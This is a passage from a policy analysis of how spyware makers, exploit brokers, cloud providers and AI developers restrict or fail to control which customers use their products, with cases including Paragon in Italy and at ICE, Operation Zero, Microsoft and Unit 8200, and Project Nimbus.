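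Paragon could therefore enforce its ban on targeting journalists only if someone else discovered a target and the customer then agreed to a check. In Italy, WhatsApp discovered the targets, but the agencies refused the check. Paragon could still stop supplying them, as NSO can when a customer withholds its log, but only on suspicion. If the agencies had agreed, a search for one phone number might have settled whether they had hacked Cancellato. It would not have settled the activists' cases, because the parties could agree on whom the agencies had targeted and still disagree about whether the contract allowed it.

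Customers have good reason to want this arrangement, because a foreign company that could read an intelligence agency's target list would be a security risk. Democracies have as much reason to worry about that as autocracies do, so selling to more trustworthy governments did little to improve Paragon's ability to see how its spyware was used after a sale.

Graphite hides inside legitimate apps, which makes it hard for an investigator to find on a phone, but app makers collect crash reports and other diagnostic data that may reveal it. Citizen Lab considers this a tradeoff in Paragon's design. WhatsApp had no contract with the Italian agencies, but it learned more about whom Paragon's customers were targeting than Paragon says it knew.

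### The US immigration agency

Paragon has mentioned the United States more readily than any other customer. The Drug Enforcement Administration had used Graphite by 2022, according to a New York Times report that Citizen Lab cites. On September 27, 2024, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon's US branch for an unspecified product. The Biden White House ordered a review, and ICE issued a stop-work order on October 8, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICE Reinstates Contract with Spyware Vendor Paragon*.

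The review concerned Executive Order 14093, Biden's 2023 order on commercial spyware. The order bars federal agencies from buying such spyware only if it poses a significant security risk to the United States or a risk of misuse by foreign governments. An agency must consider how the product's other customers have used it, whereas Paragon's rule is based on who the buyer is.

ICE lifted the stop-work order on August 30, 2025, in a procurement notice first reported in Poulson's *ICE reactivated its $2 million contract with Israeli spyware firm Paragon*. By then researchers had confirmed Graphite on the phones of two Italian activists and two journalists, which seems to be the sort of evidence the executive order covers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute urges Congress to limit ICE's access to spyware technologies* raised the concern that parts of the government were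 ignoring its own vetting requirements.

Paragon had meanwhile come under American ownership. On December 13, 2024, its shareholders transferred all their shares to Paragon Parent Inc., a Delaware company, reportedly for $500 million and up to $400 million more if Paragon met performance targets. Press reports identify the buyer as AE Industrial Partners, a Florida investment firm that planned to merge Paragon with REDLattice, a US cybersecurity company it owned a stake in. Access Now's *Paragon* (2025) calls AE Industrial the majority owner, but Paragon Parent does not publish its shareholders.

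Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the new ownership let ICE circumvent the order, which he described as banning spyware under foreign control. An American owner may reduce the risk that a foreign state uses the product to spy on US officials, but it does not stop foreign governments that already have the spyware from misusing it.

ICE's use of Graphite in 2026 is unproven. ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, told members of Congress on April 1 that he had approved a commercial spyware tool for use against fentanyl traffickers and foreign terrorist organizations, but he did not name it. Access Now identified the tool as Paragon's. However, ICE had closed out the Paragon contract on January 20, and the Department of Homeland Security said in May that ICE had "no relationship" with Paragon or its new owner. The department would not say whether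 agents could still get Paragon's tools through a third party, according to KETR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026).

Lyons also certified that the tool complied with Executive Order 14093, so ICE still treated the order as binding in April 2026. Outsiders cannot check his judgment without knowing which product he approved. When the news site 404 Media sued for the Paragon contract, ICE gave Paragon a chance to request redactions, then released the contract heavily redacted. 404 Media's *We sued ICE to get its spyware contract* calls the redactions an overreaction.

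### How much protection the rule gives

Paragon's rule probably prevents some harm. A government that jails its critics without a fair trial can do more damage with Graphite than one that has to justify itself in court, and a flat exclusion leaves a sales department little room to argue for a lucrative exception. But the rule is applied to a country only once, before the sale, and doesn't cover which agency will use the spyware, or on whom. Citizen Lab argues that the temptation to misuse such tools is so great that democracies will give in to it too. Its examples include Mexico, where it links Pegasus abuses to two successive governments.

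The best defense of selling only to democracies is that their parliaments, courts and newspapers can discover abuse and act on it. Italy's experience supports this. Cancellato published his own story, legislators inspected the agencies' systems, and prosecutors later confirmed a hack that the committee had treated as doubtful. The committee also found that the agencies needed a prosecutor's approval to intercept live messages but only the government's to copy stored ones, and it urged parliament to require the same approval for both. An authoritarian customer would be very unlikely to publish any of this.

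But the Italian institutions started work only after an American company, with investigative help from a Canadian laboratory, issued a warning. Almost two years later, they have not established who hacked Cancellato. COPASIR also asked parliament and the government to consider having a public body check whether surveillance is lawful before a messaging company warns the target. Casarini and Caccia, whose surveillance the committee considered lawful, might never have learned of it under such a rule.

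## Exploit brokers: who may buy unknown software flaws

Spyware such as Pegasus or Graphite needs a way into the phone, and spyware companies do not always find one themselves. Some buy exploits from exploit brokers, which buy them from researchers and resell them, mostly to governments. Intelligence agencies with their own hackers also buy from brokers. The buyer receives code and knowledge of a flaw and can copy both, so most of the broker's control lies in deciding whom to sell to.

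### From the researcher to the government

DeSombre Bernsen (2025) consulted about thirty people in the industry and government for *Crash (exploit) and burn*, her account of the exploit trade. Many were her colleagues and many asked for anonymity, so her figures are insiders' estimates.

A researcher starts by searching the code of a widely used product for a mistake, then works out whether an attacker could use it, how reliably the attack works and on which versions. Creating an exploit for a popular product can take six to eighteen months of full-time work. Modern phones have several layers of defense, so an attack usually requires a chain of several exploits, and a company missing one may buy it from a broker.

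Finding a customer is also hard, because a seller usually needs an existing government contract or a personal contact inside an agency. Researchers without either, many of them foreigners, sell to a broker, who sells to an agency or to another broker. Somebody also has to test the exploit, and the longer this takes, the more time the product's maker has to find and fix the flaw.

A former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who doesn't know the market might sell a good flaw for $100,000, and that the final customer could pay $750,000 to $1 million. *Mythical Beasts*, a March 2026 brief from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reports that each broker in a chain adds 10 to 15% to the price. Even at 15%, it would take about 15 resales to turn $100,000 into $750,000, so someone in the official's example was probably taking a much larger cut.

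Some governments pay for a single exploit, and others pay a flat yearly fee for everything a firm finds. In 2012 the US National Security Agency bought a 12-month subscription from Vupen, a French exploit seller, according to The Stack, though it may only have wanted to track what Vupen had. Two agencies can share the cost of an exploit, but they rarely do, because moving money between them is slow. Agencies often want an exploit to themselves. Some of DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees avoided selling even unrelated products to a second agency for fear of annoying the first.

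An exploit loses much of its value once the software maker fixes the flaw, though it still works on devices without the update. The maker may learn of the flaw from an attack or from another researcher. Independent discoveries of the same flaw are becoming more common because so many researchers study the same few products.

Some brokers publish what they will pay. On September 26, 2023, the Russian broker Operation Zero offered "from $200,000 up to $20,000,000" for ways into iPhones and Android phones (Paganini, 2023, *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits*). SecurityWeek read this as a hundredfold price increase, but it could equally be a range. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, announced a total budget of $30 million in 2024, according to Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*. These figures are advertisements aimed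 at researchers, and actual payments can be much smaller. The US government says Operation Zero paid $1.3 million for eight stolen exploits, an average of about $160,000 each.

### Which side the buyer is on

NSO scores countries and Paragon says it sells only to democracies. Exploit sellers mostly choose buyers by alliance.

On the Western side, the Atlantic Council interviewed intermediaries who connect researchers with buyers in Europe and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Trenchant, a unit of the US defense contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools, has a similar rule. Prosecutors said it intended its tools for the US government and allied partners, according to CyberScoop, but they did not name the allies. DeSombre Bernsen found that a US company that supplies Washington can often sell to the other four Five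 Eyes governments without much concern. She pointed out that the governments, not the companies, formed this group.

Operation Zero has the opposite rule. In 2023 it described its end user as "a non-NATO country", which SecurityWeek took to mean that its clients were all Russian. But its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, later set up a company in Dubai and expected it to do business in Asia and the Middle East, according to the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). The US Treasury also accused Operation Zero of using social media to seek business with foreign intelligence agencies, teiss reported. If the accusations are right, the rule excluded Russia's adversaries but did not confine sales to Russia.

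Some sellers were less selective. Thomas Lim, founder of the Singaporean exploit firm COSEINC, said on a podcast in 2014 that he would "not have a problem selling something to the Chinese government". China's data security and vulnerability rules give the state first claim on newly discovered flaws, according to Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*. Chinese researchers therefore have much less freedom to choose their customers than American or Singaporean researchers do.

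None of these rules depends on what the buyer will do with the exploit. Ireland and North Korea are both outside NATO, so both would qualify under Operation Zero's wording. A strict Five Eyes rule would exclude Uruguay, a stable democracy, because it is not in the alliance. Selling by alliance is practical because a broker can rarely investigate a foreign intelligence agency but can easily check whether its country is an ally. It also makes the buyer less likely to use the exploit against the broker's own country, but it does not protect a journalist whom an allied government wants to spy on.

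The US government's attitude to brokers also depends on whom they supply. After the Williams case, the US Attorney in Washington called international cyber brokers "the next wave of international arms dealers", though US agencies themselves rely on private exploit sellers.

### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

Peter Williams, an Australian, worked at Trenchant, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hacking Firm Boss Pleads Guilty to Stealing, Selling Secrets* (2025). The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, which does not name the employer, says that from about 2022 to 2025 he used his access to the company's secure network to steal at least eight exploit components. He sent them, encrypted, to a Russian broker that publicly said its customers included the Russian government.

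He sold the components under written contracts for a payment on delivery and further payments for support. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the price at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. The State Department puts it at $1.3 million, the same amount the court ordered him to forfeit, so he probably received only part of what the broker promised. He spent the money on houses, holidays, watches and jewelry. His employer lost $35 million.

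Williams pleaded guilty on October 29, 2025, to two counts of theft of trade secrets, each with a maximum sentence of ten years. On February 24, 2026, Judge AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release. He also had to forfeit cryptocurrency, a house and other property. He acknowledged harming the intelligence services of the United States and Australia.

It is less clear how much the tools harmed other people. The US Attorney said in October that attackers had "likely used" them against numerous victims, and in February that the tools "would have allowed" Russia to get into millions of devices, but she identified no victims. The Treasury said that Operation Zero resold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026).

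The United States sanctioned Operation Zero on the day of the sentencing. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2026), listed four people and three companies:

- Zelenyuk
- his assistant, Marina Vasanovich
- two men it accused of assisting him, Oleg Kucherov and Azizjon Mamashoyev
- Matrix LLC, the legal name of Operation Zero
- Special Technology Services, Zelenyuk's company in Dubai
- Advance Security Solutions, a company with addresses in Dubai and Tashkent that OFAC linked to Mamashoyev

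The order froze any property they had within US jurisdiction and generally barred Americans from dealing with them. The State Department also sanctioned Zelenyuk, Operation Zero and the first Dubai company under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. This was the first time the government had enforced that act, according to Baker McKenzie.

The sanctions probably do little to a Russian broker's sales at home. They could matter more abroad, because foreigners who do business with the listed people and companies risk sanctions too, which might deter a bank in Dubai or a researcher with a flaw to sell. The State Department thought Zelenyuk had set up the Dubai company partly to get around existing sanctions on Russian bank accounts.

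Williams was convicted of theft, and the main findings against Zelenyuk and Operation Zero also concern stolen trade secrets. Selling exploits is not in itself illegal, though export controls, including those coordinated through the Wassenaar Arrangement, cover some sales. If Operation Zero had bought similar exploits from the researcher who discovered them, the trade-secrets case against it would have been much harder to make. The law protected Trenchant's choice of customers only indirectly, by protecting its property.

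### When exploits leak

Trenchant's rule on buyers was about as strict as such a rule can be, and the Justice Department did not accuse the company of breaking it. Operation Zero still got the tools because Williams, an insider, sold them. Vetting would not have stopped him because it applies only to buyers who come to the company. Internal controls, such as limits on what one manager can copy, might have prevented the sale.

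A seller also can't recall an exploit once someone has copied it. The closest equivalent to NSO's kill switch is to tell the product's maker about the flaw so the maker can fix it. But a fix also takes the exploit away from the seller's legitimate customers, and it doesn't help people who never update their phones.

A set of iPhone exploits called Coruna shows how far such tools can spread. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traced it through three groups of users in 2025. In February, Google captured parts of it in use by a customer of a surveillance company. By the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group had hidden the same exploits on many hacked Ukrainian websites to attack selected visitors using iPhones. At the end of the year, Google found the whole kit on many fake Chinese financial sites run by criminals who wanted cryptocurrency and attacked visitors from any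 country.

The Coruna kit contained 23 exploits that together worked on iPhone software released from September 2019 to December 2023. Apple had fixed one of the flaws in January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw anyone use the kit. Exploits can therefore remain useful long after a fix, especially to criminals who can attack thousands of people and need only some of them to have outdated phones. According to SecurityWeek, the security firm iVerify called the use of Coruna the first publicly observed mass attack on iPhones.

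Researchers think the Coruna exploit kit may have begun as an American tool, according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026). Google noted that the kit's developers wrote their comments in native English, but British or Australian developers would have done the same. Google could not tell how the kit passed from one group to the next, though it suspected an active market in "second hand" exploits. The case is good evidence that exploits leak, but it does little to implicate any particular seller, because a careless customer, a thief or a broker could have been responsible.

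### A market that hides its own supply chain

Legal resale can also put an exploit out of the first seller's control. The Atlantic Council distinguishes brokers, who often sell a single exploit, from resellers, who repackage a whole product with training or technical support. Both can put several companies between the maker and the user. In 2021, for example, Bangladesh bought surveillance technology from the makers of the Predator spyware through intermediaries. The makers' reseller, Passitora, sold it to Toru Group, a Swiss company operating out of the British Virgin Islands. In 2018, Bangladesh had acquired Israeli technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand, despite its ban on direct trade with Israel.

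NSO used intermediaries as well. The Atlantic Council counts ten that helped sell Pegasus, and says the Mexican ones wrote vague contracts that hid both the product and its maker. A vendor may vet its final customer carefully, but outsiders can hardly check this if the contract doesn't show what the customer bought.

Researchers have tried to map the whole market. According to DeSombre Bernsen, the Atlantic Council's 2024 dataset covered 435 companies and people, including 49 spyware vendors, 20 suppliers and 95 investors. The Record reported that the next edition added four vendors, ten suppliers and seven resellers and brokers. By March 2026 the market had more than 500 participants in over 40 countries, according to Panagiotopoulos's *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (2026). These totals are minimums. The Atlantic Council considers brokers and resellers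 "almost assuredly underrepresented". A rise in their number may only reflect a more thorough search.

One broker's refusal seldom determines whether a government gets an exploit, because there are many other possible sources. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees thought that thousands of people worldwide could find and exploit zero-days, and AI models that find flaws may add to the supply. Price may keep out more buyers than brokers' rules do. The Atlantic Council found that successive markups make the best tools too expensive for smaller states and agencies. These prices exclude poor governments whether or not they would abuse the tools, while rich governments that would abuse them can still afford them.

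### The case for secrecy

Brokers have good reasons for keeping quiet. An exploit is worth most while the product's maker doesn't know about the flaw, and a published customer list could help a target guess who is attacking. Some agencies won't tell their suppliers which product they want to break into, and a few have bought a firm's entire catalog to hide which exploit they needed. Researchers are also targets. North Korean hackers have tried to steal their work since 2022, and foreign spies approach them at conferences, pretending to work for Five Eyes governments.

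Exposure can also damage operations that many people would support. In 2020 and 2021, Google's security researchers shut down Western governments' hacking operations against terrorists by publicly exposing the Android and Chrome flaws they relied on. If agencies may lawfully hack terrorists, someone has to supply the tools, and a supplier that published its customers and products would soon have little to sell.

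Critics reply that nobody can check a broker's claim to serve only lawful agencies. Because the trade is secretive, even a researcher who sells to a middleman may never learn which governments ended up with the flaw. If a supposedly exclusive exploit turns up elsewhere, the buyer has to take the seller's word that someone else discovered it independently. The Atlantic Council's interviewees said that competition for the most valuable exploits tempts intermediaries to sell the same one to different vendors. Brokers who do this have a strong reason to defend confidentiality, because it helps hide the duplicate sales.

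Secrecy also leaves everyone who uses the flawed product at risk, because the maker can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about. The US government has a procedure for weighing this risk. When it buys a single exploit, officials from several agencies decide whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for their own use, though an agency with a pressing security need can get a waiver. The procedure applies only after the government has bought the exploit, so it doesn't cover brokers' sales to anyone else.

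Brokers could disclose more about their business to a government without making it public. The Atlantic Council proposes requiring any broker or reseller that bids for US government cyber contracts to disclose its suppliers, investors, subcontractors and parent companies. Officials could then find out whether an exploit came from a sanctioned firm without revealing the flaw to anyone else. The proposal would not make brokers disclose their other customers.

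## Microsoft, Google and Amazon: cloud services for the Israeli military

A cloud company rents out storage and processing power, so unlike an exploit broker, it can cut a customer off years after the sale. Microsoft cut off part of Israel's Ministry of Defense in September 2025. Google and Amazon also supply the Israeli government, but their contract reportedly forbids them to cut it off.

### Unit 8200's recordings

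Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, once kept intercepted phone calls on its own servers, which had room for the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it regarded as suspects. Yossi Sariel, who took command in 2021, wanted to store far more. Late that year he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and engineers from Microsoft and the unit then built a separate area for the unit on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The unit's goal was "a million calls an hour", according to *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, an August 2025 article in +972 Magazine based on a joint investigation with The Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call.

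Leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 the Israeli military was storing 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, enough for about 200 million hours of audio. Dozens of army units bought cloud services from Microsoft, so it is unknown how much of the data was phone calls.

The evidence for how the army used the recordings comes from anonymous intelligence sources. Three said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it found "the excuse" in the recordings. Several sources said the system had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

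Microsoft told the reporters that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. After publication, an army spokesperson denied that Microsoft had ever worked with the army on storing or processing data. Microsoft's own findings the next month are hard to reconcile with that denial.

### Two reviews

In February 2025, the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had soared after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Microsoft employees were also protesting. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that a first review, conducted internally and by an outside firm, had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that Israel's defense ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents.

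Microsoft said the August investigation contained "additional and precise allegations". On August 15 the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical consultants, to examine them. On September 25, before the firm had finished, Smith told employees that evidence supported parts of the story and that Microsoft had disabled some of the ministry's services.

SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*, which carries an Associated Press report, describes this as evidence that the ministry had violated the terms of service. Smith was more careful, writing that Microsoft was taking steps "to ensure compliance" without saying outright that the ministry had broken a term. Microsoft seems to have acted on strong suspicion and left the ministry to show that its use was allowed.

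Microsoft has not publicly explained why the first review found nothing. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, suggests that employees in Israel, some of them veterans of Unit 8200, may have hidden what they knew when the reviewers questioned them. This is plausible, but the commentary offers little evidence for it.

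### What a cloud company can see

Covington's investigators worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages. These records don't show what is in a customer's files, which Microsoft had promised not to open. Investigators can't tell from the amount of storage a customer uses whether it holds intercepted calls or training videos.

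Microsoft therefore needed information from people who knew what the files were, and those people were talking to reporters. A shareholder proposal published by IPJC (2026), a faith-based group that campaigns among investors, stressed that The Guardian, rather than Microsoft's own human rights checks, had identified the misuse.

The privacy promise explains only part of this failure, because some of the reporters' evidence came from Microsoft's own leaked documents. According to +972 Magazine, the unit had told Microsoft that it intended to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. One internal document recorded daily contact between Microsoft and the unit. An intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had heard that the unit had run out of space for audio files, and added that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it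 out". Microsoft says it was never aware that anyone was using its services to surveil civilians. Even if its headquarters knew nothing, it could have learned a good deal by questioning its own staff more closely, without opening customer files.

Microsoft acknowledged in May 2025 that it could not see into the ministry's government cloud, because other companies supply it. Amazon, one of those companies, says it cannot see the programs and data its customers run.

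### What the cut-off changed

Microsoft disabled specific cloud storage and AI subscriptions. It still sells Israel's defense ministry software, professional services, Azure storage and AI services, including translation, and it still helps protect Israel's networks from attack. The Associated Press asked how Microsoft would stop the military from moving the surveillance to another of the military's hundreds of Azure subscriptions. The company would not answer, and it would not confirm that Unit 8200 was the customer it had cut off.

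The data may have gone to a competitor, Amazon Web Services. According to CBS News, intelligence sources told The Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data there. Neither Amazon nor the army replied to the newspaper. In June 2026, Microsoft still said only that the ministry had apparently planned the transfer.

An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that Microsoft's decision caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the army. The official spoke anonymously and had an obvious reason to play down the effect. *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security*, an op-ed on the Israel Democracy Institute's website, said the cut-off had already affected signals intelligence but gave no details. If the official is right, Microsoft stopped hosting the recordings but did little to stop the surveillance.

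Hossam Nasr, whom Microsoft had fired after protests over its work for Israel, called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but pointed out that it covered a small subset of services to one unit. Amnesty International welcomed the decision and, according to IHRB, asked Microsoft to examine all its contracts with Israel for surveillance and AI products. KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reports that organizers were still demanding that the company cut its ties with the Israeli military in August 2026, a year after protesters set up an encampment at its headquarters.

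### The changes of June 2026

The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reported that Microsoft announced the end of the inquiry in early June 2026. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft had promised to publish them, but the public summary covers them in a single paragraph. It mentions the ministry's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services, but does not specify which other parts of the story the evidence supported.

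The company announced five changes:

- a stronger review before it signs contracts related to national security
- closer oversight of employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States
- periodic reviews of its usage policies and how they apply when circumstances change
- more guidance for employees on what the policies mean in practice
- a new channel through which employees can report misuse, anonymously if they wish

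Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review* describes the periodic reviews as checks on whether customers are complying. Microsoft itself promises only to review the policies and how they apply, and does not mention auditing customers.

The changes to clearances and reporting probably matter most. An employee with an Israeli security clearance might know what a military customer is doing but be unable to tell a manager abroad. Microsoft has not said that this happened, but it would help explain the first review. Under the new rules Microsoft still won't look at customers' files, so it will depend on people to report misuse, and it has made it easier for its own employees to do so before the press does.

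Microsoft also replaced managers at its Israeli subsidiary. Alon Haimovich, the general manager, left along with senior governance staff, and the subsidiary now reports to Microsoft France instead of Dubai. IHRB attributes these changes partly to the legal risk of storing the data in Europe, where privacy law is strict. In 2022, lawyers at Israel's Justice Ministry had warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead courts to restrict cloud services to Israel. Microsoft therefore had legal reasons, as well as any ethical ones, to want the recordings off its Dutch servers.

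### Project Nimbus

In 2021, Google and Amazon won a joint $1.2 billion contract to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI services. Israel's Finance Ministry announced that the project, called Nimbus, would serve "the government, the defense establishment and others", according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The contract initially runs for seven years, and an internal Google report says Israel can extend it to as many as 23.

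The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, a republished +972 Magazine investigation from October 2025, draws on leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a finalized version of the contract. The contract reportedly prohibits Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaches their terms of service. Restricting it would expose them to legal action and heavy financial penalties. Israeli officials wanted this protection partly because they feared that employees or shareholders might push the companies to withdraw. Google and Amazon's willingness to accept it was reportedly one reason they won the contract over Microsoft.

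Under another clause, if a foreign court orders either company to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel, the company must reportedly alert Israel with a payment based on the telephone code of the court's country, such as 3,900 shekels for Italy (code 39). Israeli officials noted that their demands might conflict with US law. Amazon denies having any process for getting around its confidentiality obligations, and Google called the suggestion that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong".

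Google says publicly that ministries using Nimbus agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. But The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes an Israeli government overview of the contract, which says that only a set of "Adjusted Terms of Service" applies. The Finance Ministry would not release those terms because they are confidential. Both accounts may be partly right, since the ministries seem to have agreed to some version of Google's acceptable use policy. But according to an internal Google report, that policy was mainly a safeguard against things such as computer viruses and sexual imagery, and any conflict between Google's terms and the government's requirements would be resolved in the government's favor.

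Google also maintains that Nimbus is not meant for sensitive or classified military work "relevant to weapons or intelligence services". It repeated this when protesters gathered outside its San Francisco offices, according to KQED's *Protesting Project Nimbus*. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes internal reports in which Google expected unclassified work from the Defense Ministry and from Shin Bet, the domestic security service. A separate contract was to cover classified work.

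Employees of both companies protested. At a staff meeting in October 2024, someone asked Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, how Nimbus fitted the company's AI principles, which then ruled out work on weapons and some surveillance. He replied that Google's usual terms applied. Google removed those prohibitions in February 2025. Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code* reports that Google and Amazon fired employees who spoke out publicly against the contracts, on the grounds that their employment agreements barred them from taking up controversial political issues. Such pressure contributed to Microsoft's decision, but it was much less likely to work at Google and Amazon because they had reportedly promised not to act on it.

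### How a contract can give away the power to refuse

The Nimbus documents show several ways for a buyer to stop a seller from enforcing its usage policy, and they reinforce one another.

Israel replaced the sellers' terms with its own. These let the government use any service the companies offer as long as it doesn't infringe copyright, resell the technology or break Israeli law, which the state itself makes. Before the bid, Google lawyer Edward du Boulay warned executives that Israel could change the contract unilaterally and that Google would have almost no ability to sue for damages if Israel breached the permitted uses.

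Google expected to have "very limited visibility" into what Israel did with the services. A team of its Israeli employees with security clearances could receive information from the government that they could not share with the company. Google might therefore never have learned of a breach, and if it had learned of one from a newspaper, it could not have suspended the service without breaking the contract. When reporters asked a Finance Ministry lawyer whether the companies could end the service, he answered, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no." Israel would have exclusive jurisdiction over any dispute.

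Unlike the seller of an exploit, a cloud provider can normally cut off a customer after the sale, but one that signs such a contract gives up most of that control. It could still switch the machines off, but it would have to pay the penalties. Its main chance to refuse comes before signing, and Google did examine the risks then. It hired a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility, which recommended withholding machine learning and AI from the Israeli military. Google signed anyway, and The Intercept reported in 2022 that the Defense Ministry had access to Google Cloud's full set of AI tools. Google had estimated that an Israeli data center could bring in $3.3 billion from 2023 to 2027, including sales to private companies.

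Google declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted, and insisted that "nothing has changed". The Finance Ministry called the report baseless but confirmed that both companies have "stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests". Its statement broadly supports the claim that Israel negotiated special protection, but the details rest on the leaked documents.

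Unit 8200 may have moved its recordings to Amazon, which had reportedly given up the right to cut off services as Microsoft had just done.

### Who should be able to switch off an army's cloud

Microsoft has a good case for its decision. It enforced a term the ministry had accepted, gave the ministry a chance to respond, and withdrew particular services without affecting the country's cyber defenses. The Palestinians whose calls the unit recorded had no contract with Microsoft, and those in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote in Israeli elections, so they had few ways to object. IHRB thinks Microsoft was perhaps the first major US technology company to withdraw any of its products from the Israeli army since the Gaza war began.

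The op-ed on the Israel Democracy Institute's website makes the Israeli security argument against depending on foreign cloud companies, and deliberately leaves aside whether the surveillance was justified. A compliance team in another country isn't accountable to Israeli voters or courts, and it usually can't see the intelligence that might justify a program. It could also cut off service in the middle of a war. If a company may cut off intelligence storage because it objects to how the storage is used, it could apply the same reasoning to command systems, border control or the app that warns civilians of air raids. Any government would worry about that, including one with a much better human rights record.

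Microsoft's conduct strengthens this objection in one respect. Its engineers had worked with Unit 8200 since early 2022, but the company enforced its terms only after the press reports of 2025, so a customer could reasonably complain that it had no way to predict the decision. Microsoft partly conceded this in 2026, when it listed greater "predictability for our customers" as one aim of its changes. But the larger fears go well beyond what happened. Microsoft left most of its services running, and the Israeli official quoted by the Associated Press said the army had lost no capability.

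### Sovereign cloud

A sovereign cloud is a network of data centers that a state controls, so no foreign company can turn it off. Israel did not have one in October 2025, according to Globes, which argued that building one would leave the country less exposed to decisions like Microsoft's.

Storing data in Israel gives some protection against a provider's withdrawal. Globes blamed the ministry for leaving the disputed recordings on servers abroad under a standard commercial contract, which made it easy for Microsoft to withdraw. Nimbus data is mostly in Israel, though Globes noted that most of the AI processing still took place elsewhere. The Israel Democracy Institute op-ed says local servers are not enough as long as Google or Amazon runs them. It calls for Israel to build its own capacity or at least obtain "ironclad contractual guarantees". The op-ed assumes that the companies could enforce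 their acceptable use policies under Nimbus, but the leaked contract seems to contain much the kind of guarantee it asks for. Even with such a guarantee, Google or Amazon could stop the service. They would owe Israel compensation, but Israel would still need somewhere to run its systems.

Storage is probably easier to replace than AI services. One source familiar with Unit 8200's project told +972 Magazine that buying servers would have cost significantly less than moving the data to Microsoft, although others said the military's servers could not hold it all. To replace the AI services, the state would also need its own models and the computers to run them. Globes called for Israel to have its own language models and process data locally, but in October 2025 it reported that the army still relied largely on Microsoft.

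If Israel builds all this, its army will no longer have to accept a foreign cloud company's usage policy. Reporters could still expose another store of intercepted calls, but no outside company could shut it down.

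## AI developers: refusing customers by country and owner

Anthropic and OpenAI sell their leading AI models mainly as hosted services, so like Microsoft they can refuse a buyer at the start or cut it off later. They have far too many customers to investigate each one, as NSO says it does, so they screen most of them with simple filters. Both companies refuse customers in certain places, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused companies because of who owns them.

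### Where the customer is

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where it supports its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to its models. It does not publish a list of excluded places, so a buyer in China has to infer the exclusion from China's absence. Anyone who uses the API outside the listed places, or offers it to others there, risks having their account "blocked or suspended". OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* adds that the company also blocks customers who pay with a method from an unsupported country.

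Anthropic has a similar list, *Where can I access Claude?*, for its Claude models. The lists differ slightly. OpenAI supports Afghanistan and Anthropic does not, and neither company gives a reason on its list. Both support Azerbaijan, and Anthropic supports Egypt, so neither has a rule like Paragon's of selling only to democracies. Anthropic told RTÉ and other media that it excludes companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran because of "legal, regulatory, and security risks".

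### Who owns the customer

On September 5, 2025, Anthropic announced that it would also refuse companies, wherever they operate, if their owners put them under "control from jurisdictions where our products are not permitted". The ban covers companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). In Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who works on the AI industry, called this the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major US AI company.

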